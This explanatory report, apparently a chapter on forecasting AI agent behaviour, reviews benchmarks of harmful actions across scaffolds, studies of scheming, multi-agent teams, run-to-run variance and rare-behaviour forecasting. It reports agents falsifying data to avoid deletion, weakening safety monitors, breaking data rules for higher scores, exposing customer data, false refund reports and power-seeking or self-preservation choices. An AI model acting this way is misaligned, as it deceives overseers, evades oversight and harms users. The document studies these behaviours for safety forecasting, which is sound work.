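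*V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured harmful actions in 212 software tasks that each contained a trap, such as a package that secretly sends passwords to someone else when the agent installs it. Programs checked whether the harm had happened, for example by looking for a fake password on the receiving server. Each task also had a harmless version, so that an agent too weak to do the work would not count as safe.

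The experiment tested 11 models in up to five scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and a minimal one called Mini-SWE-agent. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted each task four times, and a task counted as harmed if any of the four runs did harm. The table gives the lowest and highest share of harmed tasks across scaffolds for five of the models.

| | Lowest | Highest | Highest ÷ lowest |
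|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 28.4% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 77.0% (Codex) | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 18.7% (Pi) | 33.3% (Claude Code) | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.9% (Claude Code) | 28.7% (Mini-SWE-agent) | 1.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 36.5% (OpenCode) | 43.6% (Codex) | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.1% (Pi) | 70.4% (Codex) | 1.1 |

For nine of the 11 models, the highest rate was less than 1.4 times the lowest, so a forecast carried over from another scaffold would have been fairly accurate. For GLM-5.3, such a forecast could have been wrong by a factor of 2.7. Measuring GLM-5.3's competence would not have revealed this, since it reliably completed 96.2% of the harmless twins in both scaffolds. No scaffold was safest for every model. Claude Code had the lowest rate for Claude Opus 4.8 and the highest for Qwen3.8-Max.

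Feng and colleagues suggest that one cause is Codex's standing instructions, which require the agent to keep going until it has completely resolved the request. Mini-SWE-agent's instructions contain nothing similar. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3's reasoning noted that a requested change would expose customers' data and raised the option of pausing, but concluded that the instructions ruled out stopping to ask, and the agent went ahead. In another run of the same configuration, its reasoning concluded that the instructions did not override its judgement about safety, and it stopped.

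This explanation identifies a risk but doesn't predict its size. Moving from Mini-SWE-agent to Codex raised GLM-5.3's rate by 49 points but Kimi-K3's by only 4, and lowered the rate of Qwen3.7-Max, an older model, by 5.

Every task contained a trap, and the researchers had switched off the scaffolds' approval steps, so none of these figures is a forecast for deployment. Counting a task as harmed if even one of its four runs went badly also gives a higher figure than the rate per run.

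An agent's ability to finish a task seems to carry over between scaffolds better than its safety does. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points, but the amount of text processed per solved task differed by a factor of 40. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested four models on 58 chains of requests, each on a single codebase. Changing the scaffold left the pass-or-fail verdict the same for 67% to 90% of the chains. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, since two scaffolds that each pass half the chains at random would agree half the time.

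Ability carries over less well between scaffolds when they differ in what the model can see. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited how much text a model could read at once and compared two versions of a scaffold. The first supplied the whole conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as space ran out and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The first version produced 43 complete solutions out of 169, and the second produced 72.

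### Covert pursuit of goals

Developers particularly want to forecast *scheming*, in which an agent covertly pursues a goal that nobody gave it. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues built four realistic settings in which an agent could protect itself, acquire resources or preserve its goals. They ran most versions of these settings 100 times.

Without special prompting, almost no agent schemed. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro in a budget setting, where in 3% of runs it identified deleting the model itself as the cheapest option and falsified the data. With only 100 runs, finding no scheming elsewhere can't rule out rates below about 3%.

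Hopman and colleagues then added text to the system prompt that encouraged the agent to act independently and pursue its goals. Text written for adversarial tests raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate in the budget setting from 3% to 91%. Text taken from real products mostly left agents' rates near zero, but one passage from a browser agent raised Gemini 3 Pro's to 59%.

The researchers used this last combination to study what else affects scheming. Removing only the tool for editing files cut the rate from 59% to 7%, but with every tool removed, the rate was 63%. An engineer who tested only the first change would have thought that removing tools makes this agent safer. Other models responded to tools differently, so the result doesn't give a general rule.

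Some of the results look like self-protection. The rate fell to 3% when the researchers removed the threat of deletion, and to 7% when they made the agent's analysis less decisive. But telling the agent that the user would check the spreadsheet later, which should deter a scheming agent, sometimes raised the rate. The agent's reasoning suggested that the warning had drawn its attention to the chance to edit the file first. Hopman and colleagues conclude that no robust goal lay behind the behaviour. If so, a forecaster can't predict it by identifying the agent's goal.

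Krakovna, Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested Gemini models on something closer to real work, coding tasks in Google's own alignment research codebases. In their paper, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity*, the tasks gave the models a chance to weaken safeguards, including software that monitors models like Gemini. No model schemed without special prompting. According to *testing gemini models for scheming tendencies*, a post about this and a related study, the researchers also tried ten prompts that encouraged agency without supplying a hidden goal. Only two of the prompts led to scheming, and only in one of the three models.

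The related study used simulated workplaces, where Gemini models misbehaved in around 2–3% of scenarios. The rate rose to as much as 8% when the model running the simulation tried to provoke them. Some of the misbehaviour was role-play, in which Gemini recognised the scenario as fiction and played a misaligned AI. The simulated rate may therefore overestimate misbehaviour in real coding work. The two studies also used different tasks, so the gap between their rates doesn't measure the effect of realism alone.

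The causes of scheming may carry over from one setup to another better than its rate does. In a DeepMind test where a budget spreadsheet recommended replacing the model, removing one sentence about wiping its weights reduced sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%. Hopman and colleagues saw a similar proportional drop from a much higher starting rate. *AutoHoney*, which tested deliberately prompted agents in four production codebases, found that a conflicting goal, the intensity of a threat and the scope of the task strongly predicted scheming, while urgency had little effect.

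A forecast of little or no scheming is reasonable for ordinary coding work with the Gemini models that DeepMind tested. These experiments are much less useful for predicting which small configuration change would make that forecast wrong.

### Teams that share a goal

A larger change is to replace one agent with a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 12 business tasks in which profit conflicted with ethics. On average, teams did better on the business goals and worse on ethics than a single agent using the same model.

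Refusals caused part of the difference, but not most of it. A single agent sometimes declined to write an unethical business proposal. In a team, the other agents stopped emailing any member that refused and carried on without it. With Claude Opus 4.1, the single agent scored 2.92 points higher than the team on a seven-point ethics scale, and still 2.27 points higher after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal. Human graders who did not know which proposals came from teams also found a gap.

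*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the size of the gap is predictable. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, which would bring the average cost across all 100 to at least $1,445, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

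In one version, a single agent did the whole job, and in the other, a manager divided it among eight coders, all using the same model. The table shows how many percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases the team's program caught than the single agent's.

| | Team's shortfall in points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 |
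| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 |

On the sepsis task, working in a team seems to lower safety scores more for more capable models, but this pattern reversed on a second task, in which agents had to build a news recommender that would attract readers without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the smallest gap on the news task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. The two safety scores measure different things, so the sizes of the gaps aren't directly comparable, but the change in order shows that a forecast can't assume models will rank the same way on different tasks. A developer who tested a Mythos Preview team only on the news task would have had no warning of how it would behave on the sepsis task.

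Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. A language model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, a single agent's program caught 24 points more of the sepsis cases than a team's, but the gap shrank to 4 points once the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and in the news task they explained the gap consistently for only one model.

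The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system. It brought every model's team back to the single-agent range on the sepsis task, but left an 8-point gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task. Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. All the models came from Anthropic, so this ranking of remedies may not hold for models from other developers.

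### Agents that serve different users

The agents in those teams all worked for the same employer, but agents that share a calendar or budget may each work for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a group in which each user had a separate agent. The study used up to five models and 77 scenarios in four environments, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for merging code, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking.

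On average, groups did worse than the coordinator in every environment, but the gap varied widely. In the merge queue, Claude Opus 5 achieved 92% of the best possible result as coordinator and 81% as a group. In the computing-budget environment, the figures were 64% and 30%. As groups in that environment grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% to 25%.

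In the clinic experiment, spreading information over several calls lowered the group's success rate much more than the coordinator's. Urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar, so agents had to move routine ones. When each patient gave all the relevant facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 97% of the time as coordinator and 93% as a group. When the facts arrived over several calls, the coordinator succeeded 93% of the time and the group 57%. A test using only single calls would have made the two arrangements look almost equivalent.

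Letting agents message each other improved results on the computing budget but worsened them in the clinic. On the computing budget, Opus 5's groups achieved 30% of the best result with messages and only 7% without. In the clinic, groups achieved 70% with messages and 81% without. Clinic agents could still read one another's notes in the patient records, which may be why they needed messages less.

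In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the groups did. Other agents sent the request to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of completed runs, but it was in that agent's context when it ordered in only 47–67% of them. The scaffold delivered messages between turns, so an agent could place the order before seeing a message.

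This diagnosis led to a remedy that worked. Paliskara and colleagues reran episodes in which groups of Opus 5 agents had failed. With no changes, 46% of the reruns honoured the request. Letting only a lead agent check out raised this to just 47%, but blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised it to 73%. A lead agent helped more with the computing budget, where the problem was that nobody set priorities. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the figure for Opus 5's groups from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

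The researchers designed these scenarios so that users' requests would conflict. Real calendars may have more slack, so the size of the gaps is a poor forecast for any particular clinic. The results still give reason not to assume that a group will behave like one of its members, or that a remedy will work wherever groups fail.

### Testing a change of scaffold

Several of these surprises began when information did not reach the right call. The missing information was answer options in map-reduce and messages in the group bookings. Before running a full test, an engineer can look for such losses by recording the text each call receives and checking that it contains what the model needs. Gringras recommends this for safety instructions too. The check would have caught the missing options, but it would not have predicted that Llama 4 and Opus 4.6 would move in opposite directions.

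To measure how much a new scaffold changes the agent's behavior, the shop has to run the old and new scaffolds on the same cases. In the earlier example, a new scaffold raised the rate of false refund reports after a payment failure from 4% to 8%. If runs are independent, the shop would need about 550 staged failures per scaffold to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. With 50 per scaffold, it would expect two false reports from the old one and four from the new one, a difference that chance could easily produce or hide.

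## Repeated runs of the same agent

Chance affects an agent's behaviour even when nobody changes the scaffold. The shop could stage the same hung payment 100 times, with the same configuration and customer messages, and get four false refund reports and 96 honest replies. A forecaster could predict the 4% rate from earlier tests, but not which four runs would produce false reports, because all 100 look the same beforehand.

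### The limit on forecasting a single run

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and a perfect forecaster knows p exactly. The squared error is (1 − p)² if the run succeeds and p² if it fails, so the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If an outcome has probability p on each run, a forecaster who knows p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. A forecaster can expect to do better only with information about the particular run, such as its first few steps. At p = 0.5, knowing p exactly doesn't help, because always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 whatever p is.

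The limit is low for rare behaviours. If the agent gives false reports in 4% of hung payments, the limit is 0.038. The forecaster reaches it by giving a 4% chance of a false report for every hung payment, but the shop still can't tell which customers will get one.

Some businesses need an agent to succeed every time. If an agent's probability of success on a single task is p = 0.9, its probability of succeeding five times in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%. An agent that averages 90% over many tasks may do better. If it always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth, all five runs will succeed on 90% of the tasks. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores fell by a factor of two to three when agents had to succeed in all three runs instead of at least one.

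### Why identical runs differ

Much of the variation comes from the random choice of words, and a setting called the temperature controls how random that choice is. At zero, the model always chooses the most likely next word. Some variation remains because the order of the arithmetic can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. A different order changes how the computer rounds numbers, which is occasionally enough to change a word.

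A single changed word can substantially alter a long run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*) collected 60,000 trajectories of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and the small differences grew into different strategies.

Vague instructions add to the variation. If the shop's policy never defines an "explicit yes", the agent has to decide on each run whether "ok how long does that take?" counts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents that operate a computer were more reliable when given clearer instructions. But even when a task is well specified, an agent may follow a different plan on each run.

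### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each agent five times on every task. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing, files and code. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it.

Their measure of *outcome consistency* is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which the agent solves a given task. A task solved in four runs out of five scores (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and one solved in three out of five scores 0.04. A task solved in all five runs or in none scores 1, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks therefore scores 1, while one that has a 60% chance on every task scores 0.04, and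 only the first agent's individual runs can be forecast well.

Outcome consistency, (2p − 1)², determines the limit on single-run forecasts because it equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), and p(1 − p) is a perfect forecaster's expected Brier score. If an agent's average consistency is 0.6, that score is (1 − 0.6)/4 = 0.10. However, estimating consistency from five runs makes an agent look somewhat more consistent than it is. A task with even odds has a true consistency of 0, but the average estimate from five runs is 0.2, because chance pushes the observed share of successes away from one half.

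Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to do a task. These results partly reflect the choice of tasks. In the METR data described earlier, every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs.

The agents tended to use similar kinds of action on each run but in a varying order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a different pattern in 1,140 runs by six models on 19 tasks. Those agents reliably used the same tools in the same order and varied only the details of their requests, which had little connection with success. The study did not cover long tasks or multi-turn conversations, so task length may explain the difference. Order matters to the shop because an agent could take the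 same two actions but issue a refund before asking for confirmation instead of after.

Rabanser and colleagues also changed the conditions between runs. They had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations such as "pls". In a separate test, they made tool calls fail at random. Most models coped well with the failures, but some had more trouble with the rewording. Rewording made several models do much worse on GAIA, but most leading models lost little on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has so few possible actions that misreading a request does limited damage.

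The comparison probably makes agents look better at handling faults than they are. The software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the software itself then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would therefore leave the agent with a lasting error. A longer outage, such as a payment service that stays down all afternoon, would be a harsher test. The rewording result points to a general limit of repeated runs, since running one fixed message 100 times leaves out the variation in how customers write.

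After each task, the agents rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Recent models were noticeably better calibrated, especially the Claude models, though agents remained overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, dropping the runs with the lowest confidence hardly raised the success rate for most models, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 had even modest gains. A shop using such an agent could better estimate how many chats will fail, but it would get little help deciding which ones a person should check.

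The study used one scaffold for each benchmark, so another scaffold could produce quite different results. Running the agents at zero temperature may also have made them look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The outcome-consistency figures are best quoted from the final version because an earlier preprint contained an error in their calculation.

### Disagreement as a warning

Repeated runs can help a forecaster tell which tasks are risky. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that 82–87% of an agent's answers were correct, depending on the model, on tasks where it used at most two different sequences of actions across runs. On tasks where it used four or more, 41–65% were correct.

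Some of that gap exists because hard tasks cause both disagreement and failure. On easy tasks alone, Gemini's accuracy was 16.5 percentage points higher when its behaviour was consistent. Claude's was no higher, since it got over 90% of the easy tasks right either way. Comparing runs also fails to reveal a mistake that an agent makes every time. If the shop's agent misreads the returns limit as 60 days in all ten runs, they will agree on the wrong answer.

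Agreement between runs of one task may also be a poor guide to how an agent handles other tasks. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent that repeats itself when it retries a task from one that approaches different tasks in a similar way. An agent can be consistent on retries without being consistent across tasks, so handling a kettle refund the same way ten times is weak evidence of how it will handle a lost parcel.

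### Consistent and inconsistent failures

If an agent fails the same way every time, a forecaster who has seen it fail once can predict the next failure. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's error repeats this way by splitting it into *bias*, where the model is consistently wrong, and *variance*, where it is wrong on some runs and not on others.

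Their coding experiment used the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come with *unit tests*, small programs that check whether the code works. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and a test passes in a share p of runs, the average squared error splits as follows:

(1 − p) = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term (1 − p)² is the squared bias. The other term, p(1 − p), is the variance, which also limits a perfect forecaster. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. It ranges from 0, when every error repeats, to 1, when errors are entirely inconsistent.

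Suppose a test passes in 24 of 30 runs. Its error is 0.2, of which 0.04 is squared bias and 0.16 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%. A test that passes in only 3 of 30 runs has an error of 0.9, of which 0.81 is squared bias and 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 10%. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. For many tests together, it is the chance that a test that failed on one run would pass on another. For these two tests, it is 0.25/1.1, or about 23%.

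Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini each attempted every problem 30 times in a simple reason-and-act loop. For all three models, variance made up a larger share of the error on problems that took more actions on average. This share rose fastest for o3-mini, which started from the lowest level.

Longer problems are usually harder, which could explain this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared runs on the same problem. They split each problem's runs at the median number of actions. The two halves solved about as many problems, but the longer runs had a clearly larger share of variance. The shorter runs tended to fail the same tests each time, while the longer ones tended to fail different tests.

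The experiments don't establish why repeated runs diverge. Hägele and colleagues suggest that small random differences accumulate over a run unless something corrects them, and that actions in the real world are often hard to undo. The early divergence that Bjarnason and colleagues saw fits this explanation. If a coding agent happens to open one file instead of another at the third step, everything it writes afterwards may depend on that choice.

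*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for a similar result on multiple-choice questions. A short argument may support only one or two of the answers, while a long one could support any of them. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. The same could be true of coding problems if they have one obvious short fix and many long ones. This objection matters more to an engineer who hopes to make an agent more consistent by limiting its actions than to a forecaster, who can use the length of a task as a warning sign whatever the cause.

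### The dispute over "incoherence"

Critics objected more to the paper's conclusions than to its measurements. The paper argued that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM, writing on the forum LessWrong, objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" differs greatly from its ordinary meaning. Under the paper's definition, a model that is almost never wrong counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent.

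Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, accepted the point about the broken model but defended the measure, which describes the kind of errors a model makes, not how many. Another co-author conceded that the word "incoherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for AI safety. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead. The narrow meaning is the useful one for forecasters because it indicates whether a failure seen in testing is likely to recur on the same task.

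RobertM also pointed out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks the ability to be right, which is a serious problem for any claim about goals. If a coding problem is too hard, the agent fails it on every run, and the measure counts those failures as bias, just as it would count deliberate sabotage.

A mistake that an agent makes on every run adds to bias, not variance. Variance can therefore make up a smaller share of the error when the agent makes more mistakes, as when its pass rate on a single test falls from 80% to 10%. So the result on length does not follow simply from harder tasks producing more mistakes, as another reader thought it did.

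Another disagreement was about scheming models that behave well in tests. RobertM accused the paper of assuming that such models would not occur. Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, so its errors would show up as bias. In a reply to another commenter, RobertM wrote that such schemers would look friendly while researchers were measuring them. RobertM is right about this, because repeated runs show only what an agent does in the situations researchers test.

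The two sides also read the results on model size differently. The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, while RobertM counted more experiments in which size made no difference or helped. Sohl-Dickstein's own summary was the modest claim that greater intelligence does not consistently make errors less incoherent. Neither side disputed the link between length and variance. RobertM thought the paper could have honestly reported that result, and Sohl-Dickstein called it "extremely robust".

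The research dates from the summer of 2025, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. The closest evidence is from Rabanser and colleagues, who included models from 2026 in their tests and found little improvement in outcome consistency. They did not separate consistent from inconsistent errors, so the effect of length on current agents remains uncertain.

### Why a rate is easier to forecast

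An agent's success rate over many runs is easier to predict than the outcome of a single run, because much of the chance variation cancels out. If N runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the standard deviation of the success rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). At p = 0.5, this is 50 percentage points for a single run, 5 for 100 runs and 1.6 for 1,000.

*AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, tested one configuration five times and found an average quality score of 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of only 0.94. Yet of the 32 items that a program checked, 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Someone who knew the earlier scores could have predicted the next overall score to within a point or two, but not the results on half of the program-checked items. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), the overall pass rate of OpenAI's coding agent Codex also stayed between 62.7% and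 68.6% over five runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues found that the success rate from a single pass through the 500 problems had a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points, even at temperature zero. If the problems are independent, this implies an average p(1 − p) of at least 0.015² × 500, or about 0.11. A perfect forecaster would therefore typically miss the overall success rate by a point or two, but could not get a Brier score below roughly 0.11 on the individual runs.

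Some averages vary much more between repetitions. *AgentSWE* (2026) reports four or five evaluations of the same starting agent on each of five benchmarks, with the standard deviation of the score ranging from 4.5 to 20.8 across benchmarks. A team should measure this spread on its own tasks before trusting a score from a single evaluation.

### How many runs it takes

Comparing two agents takes more runs than roughly estimating one agent's rate, because the difference between the agents may be small. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six configurations 52 times. They scored each finished program by the chance that it would rank a late flight above a punctual one.

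Scores from identical runs of a typical configuration had a standard deviation of 0.0107, while the best and worst configurations differed by only 0.0095 on average. When configurations were compared using three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time. Reliably detecting the differences between scaffolds would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. A larger model from the same family improved the average score by 0.0091, but the smaller model still scored higher in 28% of comparisons using a single run of each.

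In ten of the 312 runs, the agent's finished program broke a rule about the data, for example by training on labelled data reserved for evaluation. Those ten runs included the seven highest scores. At that rate of 3.2%, a team that tried three runs would get no violations 91% of the time. If one of the three runs did break a rule, the team might well pick it as the best because of its high score.

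When nothing irreversible has happened, a team can benefit from the variation between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded the runs that broke the rules and kept the best of three attempts, which raised the typical score by 0.0081. Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts at the same science question, and the variance was inversely proportional to the number of attempts. The shop could have its agent draft several replies to a customer and compare them, but it can't do this with refunds, because each one sends money to the customer.

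Adding more runs averages out only the variation that is independent between runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka note that a company hosting a model can change the software or the load on its servers at any time, which would affect every run made that day. A thousand runs in one afternoon may therefore give a very precise estimate of the agent's behavior that afternoon. Spreading the same thousand runs over several weeks and many customers' wordings will give a better estimate of its behavior in later months.

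## Extrapolating from small tests and from earlier models

Some behaviours are so rare that no test run shows them, even when the runs are spread over several weeks. A shop may test its agent 1,000 times before release, while the developer of the underlying model serves thousands of shops across many millions of conversations. A forecaster has to estimate the rate of failures that no test has produced. Developers also want forecasts for models they haven't trained yet, so that they can prepare safeguards in time.

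### When a test finds no failures

As given earlier, a shop that sees no false refund reports in 1,000 test conversations has a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the true rate. If the conversations are independent and the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false reports is (1 − r)^1000, which is 5% when r is about 0.3% and smaller for any higher rate. For n conversations with no false reports, the limit is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

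If an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million runs. The true rate may be far lower, but a test of this size is too small to establish that. If the agent fails on average once in 10,000 runs, about 90% of such tests will find no failures, yet a million runs in deployment will still contain about 100. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a failure.

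### Extending the tail

A count of failures doesn't distinguish a conversation that nearly went wrong from one that was never close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, capture this difference by giving each query its own probability of failure.

The first step is to estimate each test query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's reply shows the behaviour. One way is to send the same query hundreds of times and count how often the behaviour appears. If the behaviour is a particular sentence, another way is to calculate the sentence's probability from the probabilities the model gives each word.

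They then keep only the ten highest values, because much of the risk in a large deployment comes from a few unusually dangerous queries.

The third step is to fit a line to those ten values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, shows that the largest values from many distributions approach one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel distribution, and convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). In the tail of a Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score decreases linearly with the score.

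Finally, they extend the line. The riskiest of n queries should lie near the level that only one query in n exceeds, so the line gives a forecast of its probability. Rearranging the equation gives

−ln p = C × n^(−k),

where C and k come from the fit. Every tenfold rise in the number of queries therefore shrinks −ln p by the same proportion.

Suppose that proportion is a third, and that the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour.

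| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Its probability, p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |

A developer who sent each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. Yet the forecast is that a set of 100,000 queries would include a query that produces the behaviour about once in every 60 attempts.

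The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If −ln p fell by a quarter with each tenfold increase beyond 1,000 queries, the forecast for 100,000 would be 0.6%, and if it fell by 40%, the forecast would be 3.6%. Even if the line is exactly right, the highest probability will vary with which 100,000 queries arrive. In the example, it would be between about 0.7% and 9% nine times out of ten.

A developer may care less about the worst query than about whether the behaviour happens at all. If each query arrives once, the chance of at least one failure is

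1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If 100,000 independent queries each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the total risk could be high even though no single query was very dangerous.

### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model without safety training write up to 100,000 queries for each, designed to draw out the answer. They made forecasts from a small sample of the queries and checked them against a much larger one. With samples of 900 and 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

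In the main tests of the riskiest query, which used four models and as few as 100 test queries, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of well over 1,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these misses were small in percentage points.

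The tail method was more accurate than the alternative tested, a bell curve fitted to the scores of all the test queries. The bell curve underestimated the risk of the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail method. Its forecasts of the share of queries above a given level of risk were typically off by a factor of 2,000 or more, compared with a factor of about 6 for the tail method. The bell curve does badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which contain little information about the dangerous ones.

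These results mostly concern the chance that a model produces one particular harmful sentence, or a keyword in it, but the model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. Their forecasts of the riskiest query's probability of producing the keyword were off by a factor of about 1.5. In three-quarters of cases, they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

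An estimate that is off by up to a factor of ten can still be useful for a behaviour that no test has shown, because the shop's other option, the 3/n limit, gives only a maximum. The same error would be poor for a common behaviour, which the shop can count directly.

### Power-seeking under 100,000 system prompts

The same method applies when the system prompt varies. A developer may sell one model to thousands of businesses that each write their own instructions, some of which could make the model behave badly.

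Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities. Under each prompt, the model answered multiple-choice questions that offered two actions. In some questions, one action would increase the model's power. For these questions, the elicitation probability is the chance that the model picks the power-seeking action. When it exceeds 50%, that action is the model's most likely choice.

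If the highest probability is 10% among 100 system prompts and 22% among 1,000, −ln p has again fallen by a third. Extending the line gives a highest probability of 36% for 10,000 prompts and just over 50% for 100,000. The developer would then expect about one business in 100,000 to have an assistant that chooses power more than half the time, even though no prompt in the test exceeded 22%.

In the real experiment, which also covered self-preservation and the model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere, the forecast for the riskiest prompt was off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 points on the questions where no test prompt had passed 50%. Those are the cases in which a developer needs a forecast, and an error that large would often leave it unclear whether any prompt will pass 50%. Forecasts of how many prompts would do so were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than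 10,000 for the bell curve.

The model in this experiment only chose between two written options, and Jones and colleagues caution that such answers may not match behaviour on open-ended prompts.

### What the line leaves out

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues tested only a change in the number of queries, and they point out that attackers adapt to a model and that customers put new models to new uses. Extending the line forecasts more extreme versions of the situations in the old conversations. If the shop switches to a payment service that returns garbled confirmations, the forecast won't account for them, because the old conversations contain no examples.

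The longest forecasts in the study covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. The researchers say that widely used models receive billions of queries a day. Extending the line from 1,000 test queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, twice as many as they checked. They expect the line to hold, but in one application their forecasts were slightly too high, and the error grew as they forecast further.

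The chance of a failure is also harder to measure for agents. A whole run has many steps and depends on what the tools return, so researchers can't calculate that chance from the model's word probabilities. If they measure it by repetition, a failure with a 1-in-10,000 chance takes about 100,000 runs of the same conversation to appear ten times. Jones and colleagues suggest saving effort by abandoning queries that are clearly not among the riskiest, but the riskiest ones would still need many runs.

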